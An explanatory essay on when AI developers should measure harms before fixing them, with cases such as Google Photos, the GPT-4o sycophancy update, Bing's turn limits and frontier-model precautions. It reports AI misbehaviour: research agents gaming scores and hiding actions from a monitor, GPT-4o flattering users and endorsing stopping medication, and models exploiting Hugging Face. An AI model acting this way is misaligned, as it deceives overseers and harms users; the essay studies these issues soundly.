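In a 2024 post on the challenges of red teaming, Anthropic described how it moves from finding failures to counting them. Experts in a field first probe the model by hand and work out what a dangerous answer would look like. Anthropic then makes their methods more standardised, and a language model writes many variations of their questions. This produces an automated test that Anthropic can rerun on later models. Identification comes first here because the language model can't write variations until the experts have come up with their questions.

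Newer tools shorten the wait between identifying a harm and measuring it. Microsoft says its AI Red Teaming Agent speeds up both identifying and evaluating risks. A program can attack a chatbot a thousand times overnight, with a judge model labelling every reply, and produce both a list of failures and an attack success rate. The team then appears to have identified and measured the harm in a single step.

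The list may be very useful, but the rate needs care because it reflects the attacker's search as much as the chatbot's behaviour, particularly if the attacker learns as it goes. Suppose it tries 100 topics once each and succeeds on five. It then uses its other 900 attempts on variations of those five, and half of them work. Its overall success rate is 455 in 1,000, or 45.5%, although only 5% of its first 100 attempts worked. (These numbers, like those in the next example, are invented.) An attacker that devoted fewer attempts to variations of its early successes would have reported a lower rate for the same chatbot.

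Reusing the failures as a test set can also make a fix look more effective than it is. Suppose a team sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, and each prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply each time it is sent. About 100 will fail. The team saves those 100, changes the system prompt and sends them again. Even if the change did nothing, only about 10 will fail this time, because the team had selected prompts that happened to fail once. The change would appear to have eliminated 90% of the harm.

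To avoid this, the team should send the 100 saved prompts to the unchanged chatbot again, ideally several times each, before changing anything. It would find a baseline of about 10% and then see no improvement after the useless change. One program could do all of this if it explored first, then settled on a fixed set of prompts, and then measured the baseline. Microsoft's RAMPART tool helps with the middle step.

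Automation can combine the first two stages, identifying and measuring harms, in a single overnight run, but the team still has to keep the two sets of results separate. Someone also has to notice a harm and describe it in advance, because the automated judge needs criteria for what to flag. A judge set up to flag hate speech will probably pass a polite reply that gives a grieving user bad advice, even if the software runs a million attacks.

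## Why not go straight from finding a harm to fixing it?

Hanna Wallach argued on Microsoft Research's podcast against skipping measurement, because developers need it to learn the nature and extent of a harm and to find out whether a mitigation works. These are good reasons to measure, but weaker reasons to measure *before* mitigating, because a team with a transcript showing a harm can often change its product within the hour and reconstruct a baseline later.

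### Google Photos and the "gorilla" label

In the summer of 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google's new Photos app had labelled photos of him and a Black friend "Gorillas", and tweeted about it. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied about two hours later and asked to examine his account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised longer-term fixes.

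Alciné's pictures showed that the harm existed but left its nature unclear. The app might have confused dark-skinned people with apes in particular, or with animals in general. It might also have mislabelled everyone about equally often, with a far more offensive result for some people. According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Zunger said the app had labelled people of all races as dogs. To tell these possibilities apart, Google could have run the app on several thousand photos of people with different skin tones and counted how often each group got an animal label. It hasn't published such figures.

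Later evidence suggests the problem was wider than one label. Two former employees blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Years after the incident, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company rushed to fix it before release. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reported that Apple and Google systems labelled dark-skinned figures as animals. But his white colleague said the same label had appeared on pictures of her children, so we can't tell from these reports how much more often this happens to Black people.

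Journalists who tested the app couldn't tell whether the software would still mistake a person for a gorilla, because Google blocked the label either way. WIRED searched 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) and found no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys under those names, though it did find baboons and orangutans. Five years later The New York Times tried 44 images, and the app no longer found baboons or orangutans either. Google seems to have widened the block, and a spokesman confirmed that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

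Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label "at least for a while". She reasoned that people rarely need to search for gorillas, that the mistake is deeply offensive, and that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will surface. This is a serious objection to measuring the extent of a harm first. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion, Google would have needed about three billion test pictures with no errors, so no test it could have run that week would have justified leaving the label in place.

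Mitchell's argument is convincing for the first weeks but less so for the following eight years, when Google had time to find out which groups the software mislabelled and whether its other products had the same weakness. Google may have done so, since it says it diversified its image data, but its users never got a chance to judge the results.

### Six failures in 20, then three

Suppose a team sends a chatbot 20 randomly chosen prompts and gets six harmful replies. It adds an instruction to the system prompt, draws another 20 prompts and gets three. The observed failure rate halved, from 30% to 15%, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance.

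Chance could easily explain the drop from six failures to three. If the new instruction did nothing, and luck alone decided how the nine failures in 40 trials were split between the rounds, the second round would contain three or fewer about 23% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each round, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the failure rate had fallen.

| Failures before | Failures after | Plausible range for the true change (95% interval) | Chance of so large a fall if the fix did nothing |
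|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 20 | 3 in 20 | From about 10 points worse to 40 points better | About 23% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 150 in 1,000 | From about 11 to 19 points better | Less than one in a trillion |

The small test doesn't show that the instruction failed, either. For experiments on how much AI models help people cause harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. By that standard, a team looking for a fall from 30% to 15% needs roughly 200 prompts in each round.

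They also warn researchers not to treat a statistically insignificant result as proof of no difference, and this applies to side effects too. A team that asks a model 20 harmless questions and finds no significant rise in refusals has learned very little. It should decide in advance how large a rise it could accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

Even if the second round of 20 trials had no failures, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, by the usual 95% standard. A chatbot that fails 14% of the time would still get through 20 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring that upper limit below 1%, the team would need about 300 trials without a failure.

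These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and represent the requests the team cares about. Twenty rewordings of one tester's question may all exploit the same weakness, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent trials. Retesting only the reported prompts is an even weaker test, since a filter that recognised the exact wording would get a perfect score.

Some fixes don't need a large test. If an app removes the word "gorilla" from its list of possible labels, a few checks will confirm that the word no longer appears. But those checks show only that the app has stopped producing one label. It might label a person "Animal" instead, which does much the same harm, and a team that counted only "gorilla" labels would wrongly conclude that the fix had fully worked.

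### Priorities, later updates and release

Measurement can also help a team decide which harms to work on. OpenAI, for example, lacked a measure of psychological distress among its users in early 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress, so the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations users were having with its chatbot. After August 2025 it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

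A team that measures harms may give priority to whatever it can count. A frequency doesn't measure severity, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed or how many would have been unwell anyway. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. A team still has to use judgement to weigh a rare catastrophe against a common annoyance. But with no estimate of either, it will probably work on whichever harm somebody complained about most recently.

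A later update can also undo a fix, and a team that patched the problem without building a test for it may not notice when it returns.

Such a test is less helpful against new harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks measure harms people already know about. In one operation, they connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could persuade people to fall for scams, which no existing benchmark would have covered. A developer who refused to act without a validated measurement might have to wait for someone to define the harm first. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that red teams help define new harms and build tests for them, which is sensible but takes time.

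Finally, measurements can justify a decision to release a product. Ray reports that at Microsoft they help leaders decide if and when a system is ready. A manager under pressure to meet a deadline will find a failure rate harder to dismiss than a tester's unease. But a good number can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research finding that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable, so a company can present gains in capability as progress in safety. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when its numbers were good but didn't measure the harm in question.

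### The GPT-4o update

A sycophantic chatbot tends to please users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users reported that it endorsed decisions to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

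OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals determine which replies a model learns to produce more often. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

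Before release, the company put the update through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

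OpenAI also ran safety tests, but these mostly concerned malicious users. It then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update, and it chose to launch. It now says this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

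OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a kind of harm, but it seems to have released the GPT-4o update without measuring it. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for testing it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

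The episode also counts against relying on measurements. OpenAI had plenty of favourable numbers, and its managers gave them more weight than a warning that turned out to be right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said the team responsible for the model's tone set up a Slack channel before launch to discuss the sycophancy problem. Four employees said users in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily.

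These two readings are compatible, because the trial measured whether people liked the model. If people like flattery, a more sycophantic model will tend to do better in such a trial, so sycophancy may partly explain the good result. Managers who understood this would have had much less reason to weigh that result against the testers' unease.

A sycophancy test might not have prevented the launch. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says the company should have had one, but he also asks what it would have shown (Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*). A test of whether the model gives in when a user insists on a false fact might well miss a model that praises a terrible business plan. Delaying the update because of the testers' doubts would have worked without any new test. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned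 out fine, so this one correct warning is little help in deciding how much weight to give the next.

OpenAI has promised changes that address both problems. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or human impressions, even when user trials look good. According to Georgetown Law, by late July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification.

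Even the rollback was an incomplete fix. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. Comparing the April update only with its predecessor would have shown that sycophancy had increased, but not that it was already too high.

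### Letting software search for the fix

Once developers have a metric they trust, they can use software to search for mitigations. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and social bias, in small open models.

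For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote the code. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

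share of gap closed = (new score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The formula needs a baseline, so the agents couldn't have started without a measurement. A person can improvise a fix after reading one bad transcript, but a program that tries 150 fixes needs a way to rank them, which is probably the best argument for measuring before mitigating.

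The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). In reward hacking, a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal instead of doing what the user wants. 28 experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

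An automated search will favour anything that raises the score, whether or not it reduces the harm. A model might learn to recognise the format of a benchmark and behave well only there. Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- They never let the agents see the test questions.
- They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score 20%, although the ordinary average is 42.5%.
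- They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
- They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

The leading methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri tests. So the agents seem to have changed the models' behaviour, not just their scores. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A team that measures a harm in only one way and then searches hard for a fix may therefore improve its score without doing much to reduce the harm.

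Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or hid what they were doing from the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

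Luck can distort the results even when no agent cheats. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 150 scores will be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human ideas. A team can avoid it by choosing the winner on one set of tests and reporting its score on another.

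In the most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is less convincing than the results for the small models, where Petri served as an independent check.

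Bad measurements could do more damage as AI systems take over more of this research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent intends to mislead anyone. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer than most because fixes are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, puts this more strongly by contrasting "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human", but fallible humans choose the benchmarks, so the more cautious wording is better.

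Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, very rare or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents then have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool to turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which would automate much of the work between identifying a harm and measuring it.

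## When is it reasonable to act without measuring?

A team can reasonably act before it measures a harm if no plausible result would change what it does next, or if waiting would leave people exposed to it. It has much less excuse for never measuring, because it still needs to know whether its fix worked and what else the fix changed.

### Four ways to skip measurement

Skipping measurement can mean several things. Suppose a tester has just reported that a chatbot demeaned an ethnic group, and her team hasn't yet run its 500 test questions.

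| Approach | What the team does | What it doesn't know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving measurement out | Adds an instruction to the system prompt and closes the case | Whether the instruction works on other wordings, or causes new problems |
| Postponing it | Adds the instruction today, then runs the 500 questions next week with and without it | Very little, if it kept a copy of the old version |
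| Making a small manual check | Types in 20 variations of the tester's question before and after the change | Whether a modest improvement is more than luck |
| Assuming the worst | Blocks the whole subject, as if the chatbot failed often, until a test shows otherwise | How many harmless conversations it is blocking for little benefit |

Postponing is the easiest to defend, and NIST's framework clearly allows it. A manual check will at least expose a fix that fails badly.

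A team that assumes the worst is still making an estimate. It picks a figure from the top of the plausible range, so it needs some idea of where that range ends. Otherwise it could justify almost any restriction, including taking the chatbot offline.

### What is a measurement worth?

Decision theorists judge whether a measurement is worth making by comparing the best decision a team can make now with the decisions it would make if it knew the answer. They call the average improvement the value of information.

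Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a newly found harm is common. Users will lose 100 (in arbitrary units) if it is common and 2 if it is rare. A safeguard would prevent 90% of that loss in either case, but would cause a loss of 10 itself, mostly by blocking harmless requests.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 2 = 31.4. With it, the expected total is 10 + 0.1 × 31.4 = 13.14. A developer who has to decide now should therefore install it.

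With a perfect measurement, the developer would install the safeguard only if the harm was common, and the total would then be 10 + 10 = 20. If the harm was rare, the developer would leave the safeguard off and accept the loss of 2, since installing it would raise the total to 10.2. The average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4, so the measurement is worth 13.14 − 7.4 = 5.74. A real measurement could not be worth more than this, because it would sometimes be wrong.

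If the safeguard instead costs only 1, installing it reduces the total from 2 to 1.2 even when the harm is rare. The developer should install it whatever the measurement shows, so measuring is worth nothing. Measuring is also worth nothing for any other safeguard that costs less than 1.8, which the developer should always install, or more than 90, which the developer should never install. Measuring is worth most (about 18.5) when the safeguard costs around 28, because the developer then has no clear reason to prefer either option.

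So far the measurement has taken no time. Suppose instead that it takes 10 days, and that the losses and the cost of the safeguard are spread evenly over 100 days. With the safeguard that costs 10 in all, and a free measurement, the developer has these options:

| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Install the safeguard and never measure | 13.14 |
| Leave it off for 10 days while measuring, then decide | 9.80 |
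| Install it, measure for 10 days, then keep or remove it | 7.97 |

The best of these plans is to install the safeguard first and measure afterwards, as long as the developer can remove it. If measuring first would take longer than about 24 days, even installing the safeguard and never measuring would be better than leaving it off in the meantime. A company that has trained a model on new data or withdrawn a product may not be able to reverse its decision as easily.

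The example leaves out a lot, above all any doubt about whether the safeguard works. The developer trusted the cheap safeguard, which costs 1, and no measurement was worth anything. Suppose instead that this safeguard has an even chance of doing nothing, and that the developer could use a reliable one that costs 10. Without a test, the reliable safeguard is the better choice, with an expected total of 13.14 against 18.27 for the cheap one. With a test, the developer can keep the cheap safeguard if it works (4.14) and replace it if it doesn't (13.14), for an average of 8.64. The test is therefore worth 13.14 minus 8.64, or 4.50.

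The example also gives everyone's losses equal weight, although users suffer the harm and the company pays for much of the safeguard. A company that counted only a tenth of its users' losses would expect a loss of 3.14 and see no reason to spend 10 preventing it. The 30% is also a guess, and a developer who badly underestimates the chance that a harm is common may wrongly conclude that neither the safeguard nor the measurement is worthwhile.

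### When one example is enough

A reproducible security flaw is the clearest case for acting before measuring. In the video application that Microsoft's red team attacked, a malicious file could reach internal resources through an outdated component. The developers did not need to estimate how many uploaded files would do this, because an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it at will, even though ordinary users' files would almost never trigger it. Updating the component was presumably easy too, so it made sense regardless of the rate.

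The developers first have to confirm that the flaw exists, since some reports describe behaviour that nobody can reproduce. They should still test the patch by running the original attack against the new version, trying some variations, and checking that ordinary videos play.

The extent of a flaw can also matter after it is fixed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Log, the central record that customers use to see who did what. Microsoft fixed the logging. It also searched more than 90 million security logs from a separate system to find out which customers the flaw might have affected, and found no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Microsoft could have decided to fix the logging without this search, but it would have needed the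 results to know which customers to warn.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix in this way. A developer can replace a faulty component, but blocking one jailbreak may leave the weakness that made it possible. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates includes an October 2024 plan for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Staff would begin a patch at once and, if it wasn't ready, strengthen the safety instructions in the model's prompt in the meantime. They would then quickly retrain the classifiers but, despite the urgency, still test them against the new attack and realistic uses.

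Another argument for acting on a single example is that some content is unacceptable no matter how rarely a model produces it. If a company learns that its image generator can produce sexual images of children, it can act before finding out whether this happens once in a thousand requests or once in a million.

This is a good reason to act, but the company can't use it to decide when it has done enough. No finite test can show that the rate is zero, and even ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean results. The company could keep tightening its filters indefinitely, so at some point it has to measure how many harmless pictures they block. The rate also matters when the company chooses a mitigation. If the model produces such images readily, a filter that misses one in twenty is inadequate, and the company should probably withdraw the feature.

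### When users are already exposed

Stopping to measure before release may delay the launch, but no customers are exposed in the meantime. After release, people may be getting hurt every day the team waits, so Microsoft tells its Azure customers to quickly block the prompts and replies behind an unexpected harm and investigate afterwards. It also advises them to work out beforehand how long they would need to respond to an incident.

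Microsoft gave its own engineers similar but more detailed rules in the 2022 Standard. Goal RS2 applies to every AI system and is meant to keep the time needed to fix failures short. A team should design the system so that each predictable failure likely to hurt someone can't happen. Where that isn't possible, the team should build a fallback and record how long people would need to start using it.

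RS2.3 deals with failures that nobody knew about before release. Under this requirement, Microsoft has teams write down how they would do the following:

- return the whole system to an earlier version
- switch off individual features
- update each model
- tell customers and users what changed

For the first three, the team also records how long the change could take to reach every place where the system runs. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. A team that expected to need a week would have more reason to prepare a faster stopgap for emergencies. A team can estimate all of these times before it knows what the harm will be.

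Microsoft's Goal RS2 does not require a team to establish how common an unexpected failure is before rolling the system back. The team can postpone investigating the failure but must still do it, because Goal RS3 requires a process for reproducing failures so that the team can find the cause and prevent the next one.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Microsoft had to act quickly in February 2023, days after it opened a preview of Bing's chat feature. The chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies in long conversations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per conversation and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared earlier text that might confuse the model.

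Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the post announcing the limits, reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures help to show how much the limits would inconvenience people, but not how often the chatbot misbehaved or after how many turns.

Given the second figure, the limit also seems very cautious. If Microsoft counted both questions and replies as messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, so a 25-turn limit would have cut short only about 1% of conversations. Either the trouble often began much earlier or Microsoft left a wide safety margin, but it didn't publish enough to tell which.

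Four days later, Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that it had acted on "a handful of cases". It added that it wouldn't typically find such long and intricate sessions in internal testing, and that it was running the preview to discover unusual uses like these. The procedure that Wallach's team built to measure harms in Bing generated conversations of several turns, but they may have been too short to reveal the problem.

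Many users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft relaxed the limits in steps:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The March figures come from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and the June figures from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). In March, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the test. He gave no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much the company was responding to measurements and how much to complaints.

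Microsoft's original decision to limit conversation length still looks reasonable. The limit took effect at once, Microsoft could reverse it easily, and most conversations were short anyway. Measuring failures at each length would have given the team a better basis for relaxing it. For example, the team could have run 1,000 simulated conversations of 30 turns each, recorded the turn at which each first went wrong, and set the limit just before failures became common. Conversations with real users would then have shown whether the simulation had missed any failures.

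A quick fix can outlast the emergency. Google was still blocking the "gorilla" label in Photos eight years after introducing the block, while Microsoft began to loosen its limit on Bing within a week. One likely reason is that Bing's users ran into the limit constantly and complained, while few people search their photos for gorillas. When a team installs a fix and can't count on complaints, it should also set a date for measuring the harm.

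### When nobody can measure the harm well

A team may also lack a valid way to measure a harm. For stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, Microsoft's 2022 Standard still requires the team to evaluate the system (requirement F3.4). It also recommends that teams mitigate what they can, set up ways for people to report problems, and plan how to deal with the reports (F3.5.1). That recommendation refers to immature methods of mitigation, not measurement, so it doesn't excuse teams from evaluating the system.

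The measurement methods also have problems. Microsoft says its researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations that rely on AI judges. Misleading measurements can be worse than no measurements, as when good test results outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

If no validated test can tell whether a chatbot's reply to a bereaved user is comforting or harmful, the developers can still ask psychologists what usually goes wrong and change the chatbot accordingly. Waiting years for a perfect test would be hard to justify. But without any measurement, the developers could make things worse. For example, a chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions a death would avoid saying anything harmful about grief, but some users would feel abandoned.

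The developers can measure parts of the problem even if they can't measure the whole. They can count how often the chatbot breaks off, and how often it does so when the user is only discussing a novel. They can also ask several psychologists to read conversations from both versions without knowing which is which. If the psychologists mostly agree on which is better, that is useful evidence, and if they don't, the team should be less confident in its fix. The team should also record what it tried, because a busy team may find it convenient to say that it can't measure something yet.

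### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Companies sometimes act as if a model has one of the most dangerous capabilities before they have confirmed that it does. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of protection called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models before Opus 4 had all used ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to require ASL-3.

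Anthropic did have some measurements. It reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work. It had also ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. Anthropic therefore knew roughly the highest level of protection Opus 4 might plausibly need, and chose safeguards for that level.

Anthropic may have had little choice here, though it describes the decision as erring on the side of caution. By its own account, the policy required the higher level if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. Under that rule, an uncertain result has the same consequence as a bad one. A company therefore has good reason to measure carefully, because it can use the weaker safeguards only if the result is convincing.

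Anthropic limited the safeguards' drawbacks by making them narrow. Its classifiers are designed to detect extended help with weapons and aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. They need moderate extra computing power, and Anthropic admits that they occasionally block legitimate questions. The company tested them before release and offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. So it measured whether the safeguards worked, although it hadn't settled how dangerous the model was.

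However, how much a precaution protects depends on the standard it has to meet. Earlier in the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. By July 2026 it was instead promising to maintain or improve them for models that could help people make such chemical or biological weapons.

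### OpenAI's precautions over hacking

OpenAI has treated hacking ability in a similar way. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two risk thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. In December 2025 the company said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It pointed to scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into practice systems. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. When scores rise that fast, a company that waits for each result before building safeguards could easily be too late.

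A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was tightening its security and pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, while testing continued.

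Measuring a model like this can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's other models had recently exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. A team testing whether a model can break into computers should isolate the test before it knows the answer. This is perhaps the strongest case for acting before measuring, because the precaution makes the measurement safe.

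Assuming the worst slowed OpenAI's model development and required more computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

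OpenAI applies the same principle to individual alerts. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule makes sense if a real breach could spread quickly. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of these alerts are false, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work the rule interrupts.

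### How the companies treat uncertain results in 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed tests. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore writes a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

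Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, extends this approach. The company says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which could combine test results with evidence about monitoring and security. For sabotage by AI systems, developers would have to start making this argument as soon as the danger was plausible, though a fairly simple one might be enough at first.

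This approach makes better use of uncertain evidence than a single pass mark. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It also says it can't commit to following all its recommendations for the industry unless its competitors do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

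OpenAI's policy treats uncertainty cautiously once a danger is on its list, but whether a danger gets listed depends partly on whether it can be measured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 revision counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

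The measurability criterion is practical, since a threshold is little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But it could keep a serious danger off the list until somebody invents a test for it. OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026. In August the company said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release, but didn't say whether the criterion would stay.

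## Do developers follow the stages, and with what results?

Some large developers follow roughly these stages, at least for products they consider risky. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people get hurt as a result, because they mostly publish how much work they did or how well their systems did on tests they designed themselves. People who do this work also describe firms that start too late, aim for the legal minimum, or measure only the harms they already know how to fix.

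### What Microsoft's reviews leave out

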